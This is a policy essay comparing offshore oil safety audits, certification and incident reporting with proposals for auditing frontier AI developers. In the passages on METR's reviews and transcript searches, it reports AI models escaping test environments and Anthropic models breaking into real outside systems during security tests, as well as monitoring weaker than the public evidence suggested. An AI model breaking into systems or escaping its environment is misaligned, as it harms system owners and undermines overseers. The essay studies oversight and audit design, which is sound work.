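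The policy researcher Dean Ball had already proposed something similar in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and developers could choose whether to take part. A developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for injury or damage) when customers misused its models. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection, would still apply.

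Ball doubted that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wanted the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Certification would cover the whole company, because developers update individual models almost weekly and any definition of a frontier model soon becomes outdated.

The bargain depends on how much developers fear being sued. In a hypothetical case, a company that expected to lose $50 million a year in lawsuits over misuse might pay $20 million for certification. A company that expected to lose $5 million would not, even if its models were just as dangerous.

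A liability shield would also remove a safeguard that courts now provide. The tug owner in *T.J. Hooper* lost although its competitors were equally careless. If a private body had certified tugs without radios, and a certificate had protected owners from liability, the owner would have won. Competition between certifiers adds to the danger, since developers may prefer an undemanding one. Ball recognised the risk of a "race to the bottom" and included safeguards, with government oversight of the private bodies. Those safeguards would depend heavily on whether officials were willing to remove a certifier that most of the industry had chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

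On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that keep the state in control of who may carry out private verification of AI. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits that the law covers. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that a separate Californian regime would further fragment AI rules.

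### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license independent verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to hire one, whereas Ball's scheme would be voluntary. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), defines the largest developers as companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. According to PolicyRisk's analysis, the bill would also give the verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, whereas Ball wanted to protect the developers.

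Large developers' frameworks would have to incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices and meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. The verifier would then judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the July version defined as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This test is looser than ALARP because a company could leave out an affordable safeguard and still pass if its model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

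Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law, since practices will change. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market in verifiers. These endorsements come from a fairly small circle, as Ball held fellowships at both organisations when he published his proposal. King's argument for flexibility is still a good one because tests go out of date quickly, but private verifiers would then decide many matters that a regulation would otherwise specify.

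The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own new duties in the same areas. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe the updated version as a federal floor, meaning states could go further. The new bill also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more powerful successor with little or no human involvement. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

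### Proposals that give the government more control

California had moved in a different direction the day before. After incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, Governor Gavin Newsom had asked state agencies and outside experts for recommendations. The experts included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has argued for licensed private regulators since 2019. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the recommendations. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, and independent testers should examine models throughout training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

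These recommendations are not legally binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them from January. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes safety standards, shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Two more federal proposals appeared in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the updated FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

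| Proposal | Standards | Testing | Power to stop a model | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (updated) | No binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | House bill |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator sets up the evaluations | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government sets safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | House discussion draft with support from both parties |
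| California recommendations | State sets baseline standards | Independent testers | Emergency shutdown order | Report to the governor; related bills introduced |

The SAFE AI Act would keep the most work inside government, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait given the current pace of AI development.

### API's route and the power to refuse

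The FRONTIER Act comes closest of the AI proposals to giving an industry body the position API holds offshore, where API supplies text that regulators use and its unit COS decides who may audit. Under the July bill, a document that all the leading developers followed would have a strong claim to be a "widely-accepted" practice, so it could become part of the framework the law would require of every large developer. The members of FMF, or the founders of SAFA if it opens, would be well placed to write that document. MMS had to choose which edition of an API standard to incorporate and put that choice through a public rule-making. The AI industry's text would have less legal force than an incorporated standard, but it could gain that force without any official adopting it.

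Unlike API's arrangement for auditors, the bill would have the government license verifiers and require them to show independence from the AI industry. That difference would shrink if the Under Secretary accepted SAFA's certification as proof that a verifier was qualified. The July bill called for Congress's auditors to report every year on the verifiers' independence, which might at least reveal when it was lacking.

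The MONITOR Act keeps the strongest power to refuse a model, because a developer would need approval before release. A delay or an unresolved doubt would therefore keep the model off the market. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a model only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, so the model could stay in use if officials did nothing. The government could act provisionally for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days, and it would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing.

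Refusing a weak standard is a separate power, and the EU is the clearest working example of it. The Commission could have rejected the code of practice and written rules itself. California would gain a similar power if it adopted the November recommendations. The EU and California would both need people who can recognise a weak standard even when the companies that wrote it know more about the technology. Before 2010, the Interior Department could legally reject API's documents, but it employed too few engineers to write replacements.

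## Auditing by firms the industry pays and accredits

BSEE relies on private audit firms for most of the work of checking that offshore safety programmes in US waters meet legally binding standards. The operators choose and pay the firms, and COS, part of the industry's trade association, accredits them. The six companies behind the Joint Commitment on AI will also choose their own auditors.

### How an offshore audit works

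An operator must have its SEMS programme audited within two years of setting it up and every three years after that. eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the government's online text of the rules, sets out the steps as they stood in August 2026. At least 30 days before the audit, the operator sends BSEE a plan listing the facilities the auditors will visit, and BSEE can change the list. Within 60 days after the audit ends, the operator sends BSEE the report and a corrective action plan, which must name the people responsible for fixing the faults. BSEE can object if the corrective action plan does not address the findings, and it may check later that the operator fixed the faults.

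The operator is the audit firm's customer. Vysus Group, one of the accredited firms, describes a job for Fairways Offshore Exploration, which needed an audit within 30 days and risked heavy fines without one. Vysus's first task was to write the audit plan that went to BSEE for approval.

Operators could originally use their own qualified staff for audits instead of an independent third party, under a 2010 rule quoted in the National Academies' *Role of BSEE in Evaluating SEMS Programs*. BSEE removed that option in a 2013 rule. Since June 2015, every operator has had to use an accredited firm, and that year BSEE approved COS as the first accreditation body.

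The rules define an audit firm as an "independent third-party organization", but only the leader of the audit team must have no affiliation with the operator. The operator's own employees can fill the other places on the team.

COS also helped write the rules it works under. BSEE's regulations cite three COS documents on auditor qualifications, the conduct of audits and the process for accrediting audit firms. An accreditation body can use an equivalent process instead, and must also satisfy an international standard that COS did not write. But when BSEE assessed COS in 2015, COS had drafted some of the criteria.

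If a company's SEMS programme breaks the rules, BSEE can issue a citation, impose civil penalties or begin to disqualify the company as an offshore operator. COS can withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. BSEE can audit COS, but Delimatsis and colleagues found no enforcement tools in the regulations to use against an accreditation body such as COS. BSEE could presumably withdraw its approval of COS, but it would then need another organisation to accredit the auditors.

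Operators can also punish an auditor informally, by hiring a different firm next time. Operators submitted 50 audit reports between 2020 and early 2023, and COS had accredited five firms as of March 2021. If the work was evenly spread, each firm had about ten SEMS clients, and losing one would have cost it a tenth of that business. An auditor therefore takes a definite commercial risk by being strict, while being lenient is risky only if COS or BSEE finds out.

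### Four rounds of audits

The first round produced 87 reports between 2012 and mid-2014. Some operators had used their own staff and others had hired outsiders. Each chose its own format, and a few sent only a completed checklist. In a 2014 memo, reprinted in *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations* (BSEE, 2020), BSEE officials concluded that the reports were too inconsistent for statistical analysis. They had also heard that some operators repeated their audits to avoid reporting systemic faults.

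Accredited firms carried out most of the 60 audits in the second round. According to Delimatsis and colleagues, 47 per cent of the findings were deficiencies, 28 per cent were opportunities for improvement and 25 per cent were good practices. An operator has to put every deficiency in its corrective action plan, but it can ignore an opportunity for improvement. An auditor could therefore spare a client from having to act on a finding by choosing the milder label. BSEE challenged some of these classifications at the time and occasionally got them changed. In 2020 it still thought some "opportunities" read like deficiencies, although the audit firms said their teams decided each case by consensus.

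| Audit period | Reports | Main result | Deficiencies in design / implementation / upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to mid-2014 | 87 | Too inconsistent to analyse statistically | Not available |
| 2014 to mid-2017 | 60 | More consistent audits; nearly half of findings were deficiencies | 41% / 39% / 20% |
| Mid-2017 to mid-2020 | 52 | Most programmes existed on paper, but workers did not always follow them | 26% / 50% / 24% |
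| 2020 to early 2023 | 50 | Progress stalled in the most important elements | 27% / 44% / 30% |

(The number of reports fell mainly because companies merged.)

By 2017–20, half of all deficiencies were in implementation, meaning that operators had written a procedure but people offshore did not follow it consistently. Auditors found hoses in poor condition that nobody had replaced, hazard analyses with no follow-up, and pressure tests run below the required pressure.

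The same five elements also remained weak. Safe work practices, equipment maintenance, hazard analysis, operating procedures and the control of changes together accounted for 49 per cent of deficiencies in 2014–17, 62 per cent in 2017–20 and 63 per cent in 2020–23. The other twelve elements improved. The pattern is worrying because these five deal most directly with physical danger, while several of the others concern records, training or organisation. In 2009, before the Macondo blowout, the old regulator proposed making only four elements compulsory, all of which are among these five.

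It is harder to tell whether the total number of deficiencies has fallen. BSEE (2024) gives an average of 7.8 per audit for 2020–23, down from 9.4 in 2014–17. But the same report gives 2020–23 averages of 9.5 for deepwater operators and 11.5 for all others, and the overall average cannot be lower than both.

BSEE was more openly disappointed by the corrective actions, many of which were "remedial or superficial", such as correcting a document or restocking protective equipment. One operator emailed its incident investigators to remind them to include corrective actions in their reports. Another removed the lifting slings whose labels the auditors could not read, but did not address why those slings had stayed in use. According to three audit reports, the operator had still not fixed faults found in an earlier audit.

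Some of the praise in the reports was also thin. Some auditors used very similar compliments in many of their reports, and three findings of "good practice" were compliments to the operator's staff for their help with the audit. One might expect such praise from a firm that hopes for repeat business, but it does not prove bias, since the same reports usually listed faults too.

BSEE's known penalties have mostly concerned paperwork. In November 2013 it cited 12 operators, according to Delimatsis and colleagues. It ordered five of them to halt operations because they had not submitted audit plans and audits. The other seven had missed the deadline for completing their audits. An enforcement policy from 2019 called for limited use of citations, and the violations it listed were mainly failures to submit documents. BSEE publishes its citations without the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how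 often it has punished an operator whose paperwork was in order but whose programme was dangerous.

### Three facilities out of twenty

According to BSEE's reports, auditors must visit 15 per cent of an operator's facilities. The audit rule, section 250.1920, does not contain that figure. It requires operators to follow the recommendations on audit coverage in section 12 of API RP 75, so the figure apparently comes from the industry's own document.

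Suppose an operator has 20 facilities and two of them have a serious fault. The auditors visit three, chosen at random. The chance that they miss both faulty facilities is

18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 ≈ 0.72.

There is therefore a 72 per cent chance that the audit team visits neither facility. If the auditors choose different facilities each time, they will have visited nine after three audits, but there is still a 29 per cent chance that they will have missed both. They would need to visit 14 of the 20 in a single audit to have a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the two.

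Audits are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If ten of the 20 facilities have the same problem, a random sample of three will miss it only about 11 per cent of the time. The auditors also examine the company's procedures at its offices, where they can find mistakes that affect every facility. But a blowout can start with a fault on one rig, which the sample may not include.

The operator also proposes the list of facilities to be audited, so it could leave out its worst platforms. BSEE could use its power over the list to send auditors to the facilities that worry it most, which would be better than a random sample.

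The largest gap in audit coverage has been drilling rigs. Of the 48 rigs and related vessels active in US waters in early 2023, 24 had never had a SEMS audit, and only 13 had been included in the latest round. By contrast, auditors had visited about 84 per cent of deepwater production platforms at least once. Rigs come and go on short contracts, and some operators argue that a newly arrived rig has little to audit, or that a rig about to leave is not worth the trouble. BSEE doubted that its rules allowed it to require audits of rigs. The disaster that led to the creation of these audits happened on a hired drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon.

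The rule is stricter for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, where operators must audit all their facilities in every year they drill. BSEE can shut down their operations if it finds the corrective work unsatisfactory. A regulator can therefore demand full coverage when it considers the danger great enough, although auditing a few Arctic wells costs far less than auditing over a thousand platforms in the Gulf.

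### Better audits, but no proof of safer wells

BSEE gave COS much of the credit for improving the audits. Its officials wrote in 2017 that accreditation had made them better and more consistent. Of the reports they reviewed, 87 per cent now included an overall judgement of the operator's programme, and BSEE could compare companies.

This is good evidence that the reports became more useful, but several things had changed at once: operators could no longer audit themselves, BSEE was pressing for a common format, and companies had more experience running a SEMS programme. BSEE was also assessing a system it had designed. Its evidence is about what the auditors reported, and the agency apparently had no systematic second inspection to show what they had missed.

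The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned, in a passage quoted by Delimatsis and colleagues, that the scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation" unless BSEE independently assessed the quality of the audits. The board objected that COS belongs to API, that nothing guaranteed the auditors' independence from operators, and that BSEE was losing a chance to build its own expertise. The present rules partly address auditor independence by barring the team leader from any affiliation with the operator, but the auditor still depends on the operator's fee.

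A National Academies panel thought truly independent internal audits could work better than outside ones because they would reinforce a company's sense of responsibility for safety, although some operators were too small to staff them. The first round of audits gives some reason to doubt this, since BSEE heard of repeated audits when operators could still audit themselves. The panel was probably right that audits improve safety only if someone spots the trends and corrects the faults.

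In 2023 the National Academies noted that BSEE, unlike North Sea regulators, does not review an operator's safety system before the operator puts it into use. A poor SEMS programme may therefore go unnoticed until the next audit, up to three years later, or until a major failure.

Nobody has shown that the audits reduce accidents. In 2017, BSEE committed to comparing audit results with the number and severity of incidents, but by 2023 it had not published the comparison, according to Delimatsis and colleagues. In its 2024 report, BSEE said its safety and environmental measures were plateauing and occasionally declining.

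That does not show the audits have failed, because results might have been worse without them. All operators came under the audit rule at about the same time, so there is no unaudited group for comparison, and major blowouts are too rare to compare from year to year. BSEE could learn more by ordering extra audits for a random selection of operators and comparing their later incidents with everyone else's. With only about 50 operators, it would probably have to study minor incidents and hope that those help predict major ones.

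### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Those with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in a trial of 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

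About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For two years, the others were each randomly assigned an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. A separate team later repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the usual arrangement, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

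The factories' average pollution also fell modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator could believe the reports.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements. An emission reading is also easier to check than a judgement about safety management, because a second team can measure the same chimney, while two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a hazard analysis is good enough.

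Unlike the auditors in Gujarat's old system, offshore auditors report several deficiencies in a typical audit. They may still be lenient about the deficiencies that are most expensive to fix. BSEE could check by sending a second team to a few facilities soon after the first and comparing the two teams' findings.

It could also copy the payment system. Operators might pay into a fund in proportion to the hours worked on their facilities, and BSEE would assign the auditors. With about 17 audits a year, this would take little administrative work. Operators could no longer pick an auditor who knew their equipment, but BSEE could partly make up for that by assigning firms only to the kinds of facility they understood.

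### Auditors for AI developers

Under the Joint Commitment, each AI company picks its own auditor and presumably pays it, which is the weakness that the Gujarat trial corrected. The market is also smaller than the offshore one. A firm that audited all six signatories would lose a sixth of its work under the agreement if one client left.

News accounts of the Commitment's text mention no minimum access for auditors to models, staff or records. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the accounts mention no right to publish them. An offshore oil operator, by contrast, must send the full audit report to BSEE, which can reject the operator's plan for repairs. The AI companies could fill these gaps in their contracts with auditors, and those contracts will probably be better evidence of the audits' value than the Commitment is.

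IBTimes UK reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were developing their own audit systems and selecting outside evaluators. SAFA would give its founders much the same influence over who may audit them as COS gives oil producers. But BSEE approved COS and can audit it, whereas no government body would oversee SAFA.

SAFA could still improve on COS without any new law. It could collect the audit fees from its members, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. The reports on the plan mention no such measures. The founders might resist them, because auditors see trade secrets and companies will want some say over who audits them. Letting companies veto auditors with a clear conflict of interest would address most of that concern.

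Other proposals from 2026 focus more on access and qualifications than on money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that auditors need deep and secure access to non-public company information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. If auditors reported the level, and not only that a company "passed", readers could better judge how much the audit could have missed.

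Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still hire their own verifiers from those the government licensed. The Gujarat results suggest a simple amendment to have the government assign a licensed verifier to each developer and collect the fee. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would not depend on developers for future business, but they would need good enough pay and computing power to keep up with them. California's register of AI auditors could exclude unqualified firms, but qualified firms could still be afraid of losing clients.

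### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has already let outsiders examine its safety claims in some detail. METR, an AI research non-profit, has done most of this work. As of 2025, METR relied mainly on donations and did not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some gave it free model access and computing credits. It had less reason than a commercial auditor to please the companies it evaluated, but it still needed their permission to see anything confidential.

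Early in 2026, Anthropic gave METR some non-public evidence to help it review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), this included five passages in a fuller version of the report. METR could also draw on its own earlier measurements of the length of software tasks that several Claude models could complete. These were a little like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because Anthropic had not supplied them.

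Other companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from AI that automates research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved. This is rarely possible with an offshore audit.

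METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, covered one section of Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter any conclusion.

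The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

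So the public report would have given readers too favourable a view of the monitoring, and only someone with access to the internal version could find that out. The review was also a serious criticism, which Anthropic could have blocked but chose to let readers see. A company in more trouble might choose differently, and a veto can make a reviewer more cautious even if it is never used.

Barnes, one of the three reviewers, was also a possible scientific adviser to SAFA. There is no sign that this softened the review, but the overlap shows how few specialists there are, and that the same people may both audit companies and advise the body that certifies auditors.

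Anthropic accepted different terms for two assessments that METR published on 5 November. It gave METR extensive internal data and kept the right to remove any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and to state whether its findings depended on what was removed.

METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

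In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company-paid auditor might have found that conclusion harder to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous edition, so Anthropic controls the standard that METR was checking it against.

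Anthropic's reason for the removals is better than most companies' reasons for secrecy, since details of faster research methods could help rivals build dangerous models sooner. But the removals leave the public relying on METR's word. One remedy would be to let a second reviewer with no commercial interest, such as CAISI, read the full assessment and check whether the removed evidence supported the conclusions.

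| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMS audits | Operator, from firms accredited by COS | Operator | Offices and about 15% of facilities | BSEE receives full reports and publishes industry-wide summaries |
| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | Central fund | The plant's emissions | The regulator receives the readings |
| METR's October review | Agreed with Anthropic | METR's donors, under its 2025 policy | Internal risk report only | METR, unless Anthropic vetoes it |
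| METR's November assessments | Agreed with Anthropic | METR's donors, under its 2025 policy | Internal report and extensive other data | METR, after Anthropic's removals, which it can disclose |
| Joint Commitment | Each company | Presumably each company | Not specified in news accounts | Not specified; the auditor reports to a board committee |

### Searching every record

AI auditors have one advantage over people who inspect oil platforms. A model's work leaves written records, called transcripts, and auditors can use software to search all of them rather than a 15 per cent sample.

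But a complete search can fail in other ways. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan left out a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the group in August while collecting material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

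Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which the company's own model, Claude, reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was far more thorough than any offshore audit could be, but it still depended on Anthropic having kept the right records and on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of itself. An outside auditor could repeat part of the search with another company's model.

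The fourth incident came to light before METR had examined the transcripts, because Anthropic had to gather them for an outsider. Offshore operators may also discover faults while preparing for an audit. BSEE's reports cannot measure this benefit, because a fault that an operator fixes before the auditors arrive may never appear in the auditors' findings.

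## Sharing incident data within the industry

Auditors visit an offshore operator once every three years. Between audits, companies learn about danger mostly from incidents at their own sites or other companies'. A company that hears about a competitor's gas leak can check its own pipes before they fail, so pooling incident reports is among the most useful things an industry body can do. Sharing these reports is also awkward, because a regulator, a lawyer or a rival might use what a company admits against it.

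### IOGP's annual figures

IOGP's yearly report covers its members' employees and contractors worldwide. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) lists mostly counts and rates of deaths and injuries. The fatal accident rate is the number of deaths per 100 million hours worked. The total recordable injury rate is per million hours and includes everything from deaths to cuts that needed stitches. Companies also report what caused each incident and what the worker was doing at the time. In *Continuous Improvement Is Essential*, staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill counted 43 reporting companies for 2009 and noted that voluntary industry figures are the only ones available in countries without an active regulator.

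The latest figures are bad. *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, by IOGP's safety director, Frost (2026), reported 52 deaths in 2025. The 2024 figures below come from JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025). The 2025 hours and rates follow from the percentage changes Frost gives.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 32 | 52 |
| Separate fatal incidents | 21 | 40 |
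| Hours worked | 4,159 million | about 3,870 million |
| Deaths per 100 million hours | 0.77 | about 1.34 |
| Recordable injuries per million hours | 0.81 | about 0.76 |

Of the 40 fatal incidents in 2025, 35 killed one person each, whereas in a quiet year a single helicopter crash can double the death rate. Such a large rise in the death rate is hard to attribute to chance, although a change in which companies reported could explain part of it. The injury rate fell by 6 per cent, so a manager who tracked only injuries would have thought 2025 was a good year.

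IOGP also publishes nine Life-Saving Rules for the activities that most often kill workers, such as driving, lifting and working at height. Frost reports that 85 per cent of the fatal incidents in 2025 involved a breach of at least one rule, and that the yearly figure has ranged from 75 to 93 per cent since IOGP issued the rules in 2018. Frost concludes that the industry knows which precautions work but applies them inconsistently. That is probably right, but the percentage would be more informative if IOGP also knew how often workers break the rules on days when nobody dies. Most of the rules protect the person doing the job, and none covers how to interpret a pressure test, which the Macondo crew misread.

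Anyone can search IOGP's data back to 1985 for free and read short accounts of the fatal incidents. Starting in 2026, IOGP is also asking members about incidents that could have killed or permanently disabled someone under slightly different circumstances.

### The Center for Offshore Safety's reports

COS publishes an annual performance report using data its members submit voluntarily. The report's most serious category includes deaths, losses of well control, events with five or more injuries, and incidents that cause at least $1 million in damage. Members reported four such incidents in 2019, 14 in 2020 and ten in 2021. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) objects that COS mixes occupational injuries with process safety events, which makes the total a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

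Another COS measure is more useful because it can give a warning before anything leaks. Members report how much of their planned maintenance, inspection and testing of critical equipment they completed. In 2021 operators completed 89 per cent on average, but the lowest completed 72 per cent. COS does not name that operator, although a regulator would want to know which it was.

Bud's Offshore Energy, written by a former federal offshore official, compared COS's reports with the regulator's records. COS counted three of the 12 occupational deaths in US waters between 2020 and 2024. Most of the missing deaths, including four in a helicopter crash in 2022, happened at facilities run by companies outside COS. But COS also reported no deaths for 2024, although a worker died that year on a job for one of its members. Cox, the company with by far the most violations in 2024, was not a member. A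 voluntary scheme can therefore cover 78 per cent of the hours worked and still miss much of the worst performance.

Government data have faults too. According to the same blog, BSEE did not publish its 2022 incident tables until early 2024, and the tables left out the four helicopter deaths. In August 2026 the Marine Minerals Administration, which had absorbed BSEE the month before, corrected errors in five years of BSEE performance data. It also removed incident records from its annual summary table, though the records remain elsewhere on its website.

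### Injury rates and catastrophes

BP's injuries and spills fell by 75 per cent in the decade after 1999, but *Changing Business as Usual* lists several serious accidents at the company in the same period. In 2000 BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three potentially life-threatening accidents within two weeks. In 2003 a ruptured gas line flooded a North Sea platform with methane, which did not explode because the day was windy and nothing made a spark. The Texas City explosion followed in 2005. In 2006 a corroded pipeline network in Alaska leaked about 212,000 gallons of oil, and the leak went unnoticed for up to five days.

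The two trends could coexist because they have different causes. Slips and trips accounted for 23 per cent of the injuries that kept IOGP members' workers off the job in 2019, according to JPT's *Industry sees fewer fatalities and injuries 2019*. Keeping decks tidy reduces those injuries but does not stop a corroded gas line from failing. The National Academies add that researchers studying construction found the total injury rate did not reliably indicate even the risk of deaths.

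Losses of well control, in which oil, gas or other fluid flows where the crew cannot stop it, are much closer to a blowout. The Gulf had 79 between 1996 and 2009. After that, up to 2021, US waters had between zero and nine a year, with the peak in the 2013 fiscal year. COS's first annual report covered its members' operations in 2013. Its director, Charlie Williams, said when the report was published that the industry was "even safer than before" (Oil and Gas Online, 2015), but one year of members' data could not have shown a trend.

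IOGP sorts process safety events into four tiers. Tier 1 events are larger escapes of oil, gas or other material, and Tier 2 events are smaller ones. A Tier 3 event is the failure of a barrier without a serious escape, and Tier 4 measures track how well a company maintains its barriers. Tiers 3 and 4 give earlier warning, but IOGP did not compile industry figures for them. In 2022 it told the National Academies that it would start sharing Tier 3 data among its members. IOGP acknowledges in *Safety performance indicators* that its published process safety data come from voluntary submissions and may not be representative.

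In 2025 fewer people died in process safety accidents than in 2024, but the number of Tier 1 events was the same. Frost takes this to mean that more people could easily have died.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that every trial of some activity has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and that no trial affects another. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high value of *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so the largest plausible *p*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one that gives

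(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 100. A company with that record still cannot rule out a risk just below that, which would be far too high for something it does every week. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

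None of the 79 losses of well control became a major spill, so the upper bound on the chance of the next one becoming a major spill was 3/79, or about 1 in 26. The Gulf had five to six such losses a year, so even this record was compatible with a major spill roughly every five years. Long periods without a disaster are not much more reassuring. The National Academies point to the 20 years between the cluster of offshore disasters that ended in 1989 and the Montara blowout off Australia in 2009. The Macondo blowout came eight months after Montara.

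A clean record is weaker evidence for AI releases than 3/*n* suggests, because releases fit the formula's assumptions badly. The risk changes as developers make models more capable, and a clean record from models that could not carry out a cyberattack is weak evidence about one that can. Releases are also not independent, because models from the same developer share training data and methods, so a flaw in one is probably present in the others. If 300 releases came from ten families, and every model in a family had the same outcome, the developer would in effect have ten trials, and the upper bound would be about 26 per cent. A release also has no clear end, since users keep finding new ways to misuse a model for as long as they can run it.

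### The fight over near misses

Near misses can be a useful source of safety data because they are far more common than disasters. In July 2003 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the US offshore regulator, proposed that operators report a wider range of incidents, but it did not issue the final rule until April 2006. Most commenters had called the proposal too prescriptive and burdensome. According to the agency's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2006), MMS scaled back most of the requirements they objected to.

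The Offshore Operators Committee, a trade association, argued that reporting certain gas releases would not improve platform safety. MMS replied that platforms have many sources of ignition and that small fires can become large ones, but it narrowed the requirement to releases that shut down equipment. The committee also wanted to exempt planned flows through a diverter, which pipes fluid from a flowing well away from the rig. MMS refused, saying that a well flowing to the atmosphere "is not 'controlled.'"

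The National Commission reported that API had opposed revisions to the incident-reporting rule that would have helped identify risks. MMS names three other trade associations among the commenters but does not mention API. API may have objected by another route or to another revision.

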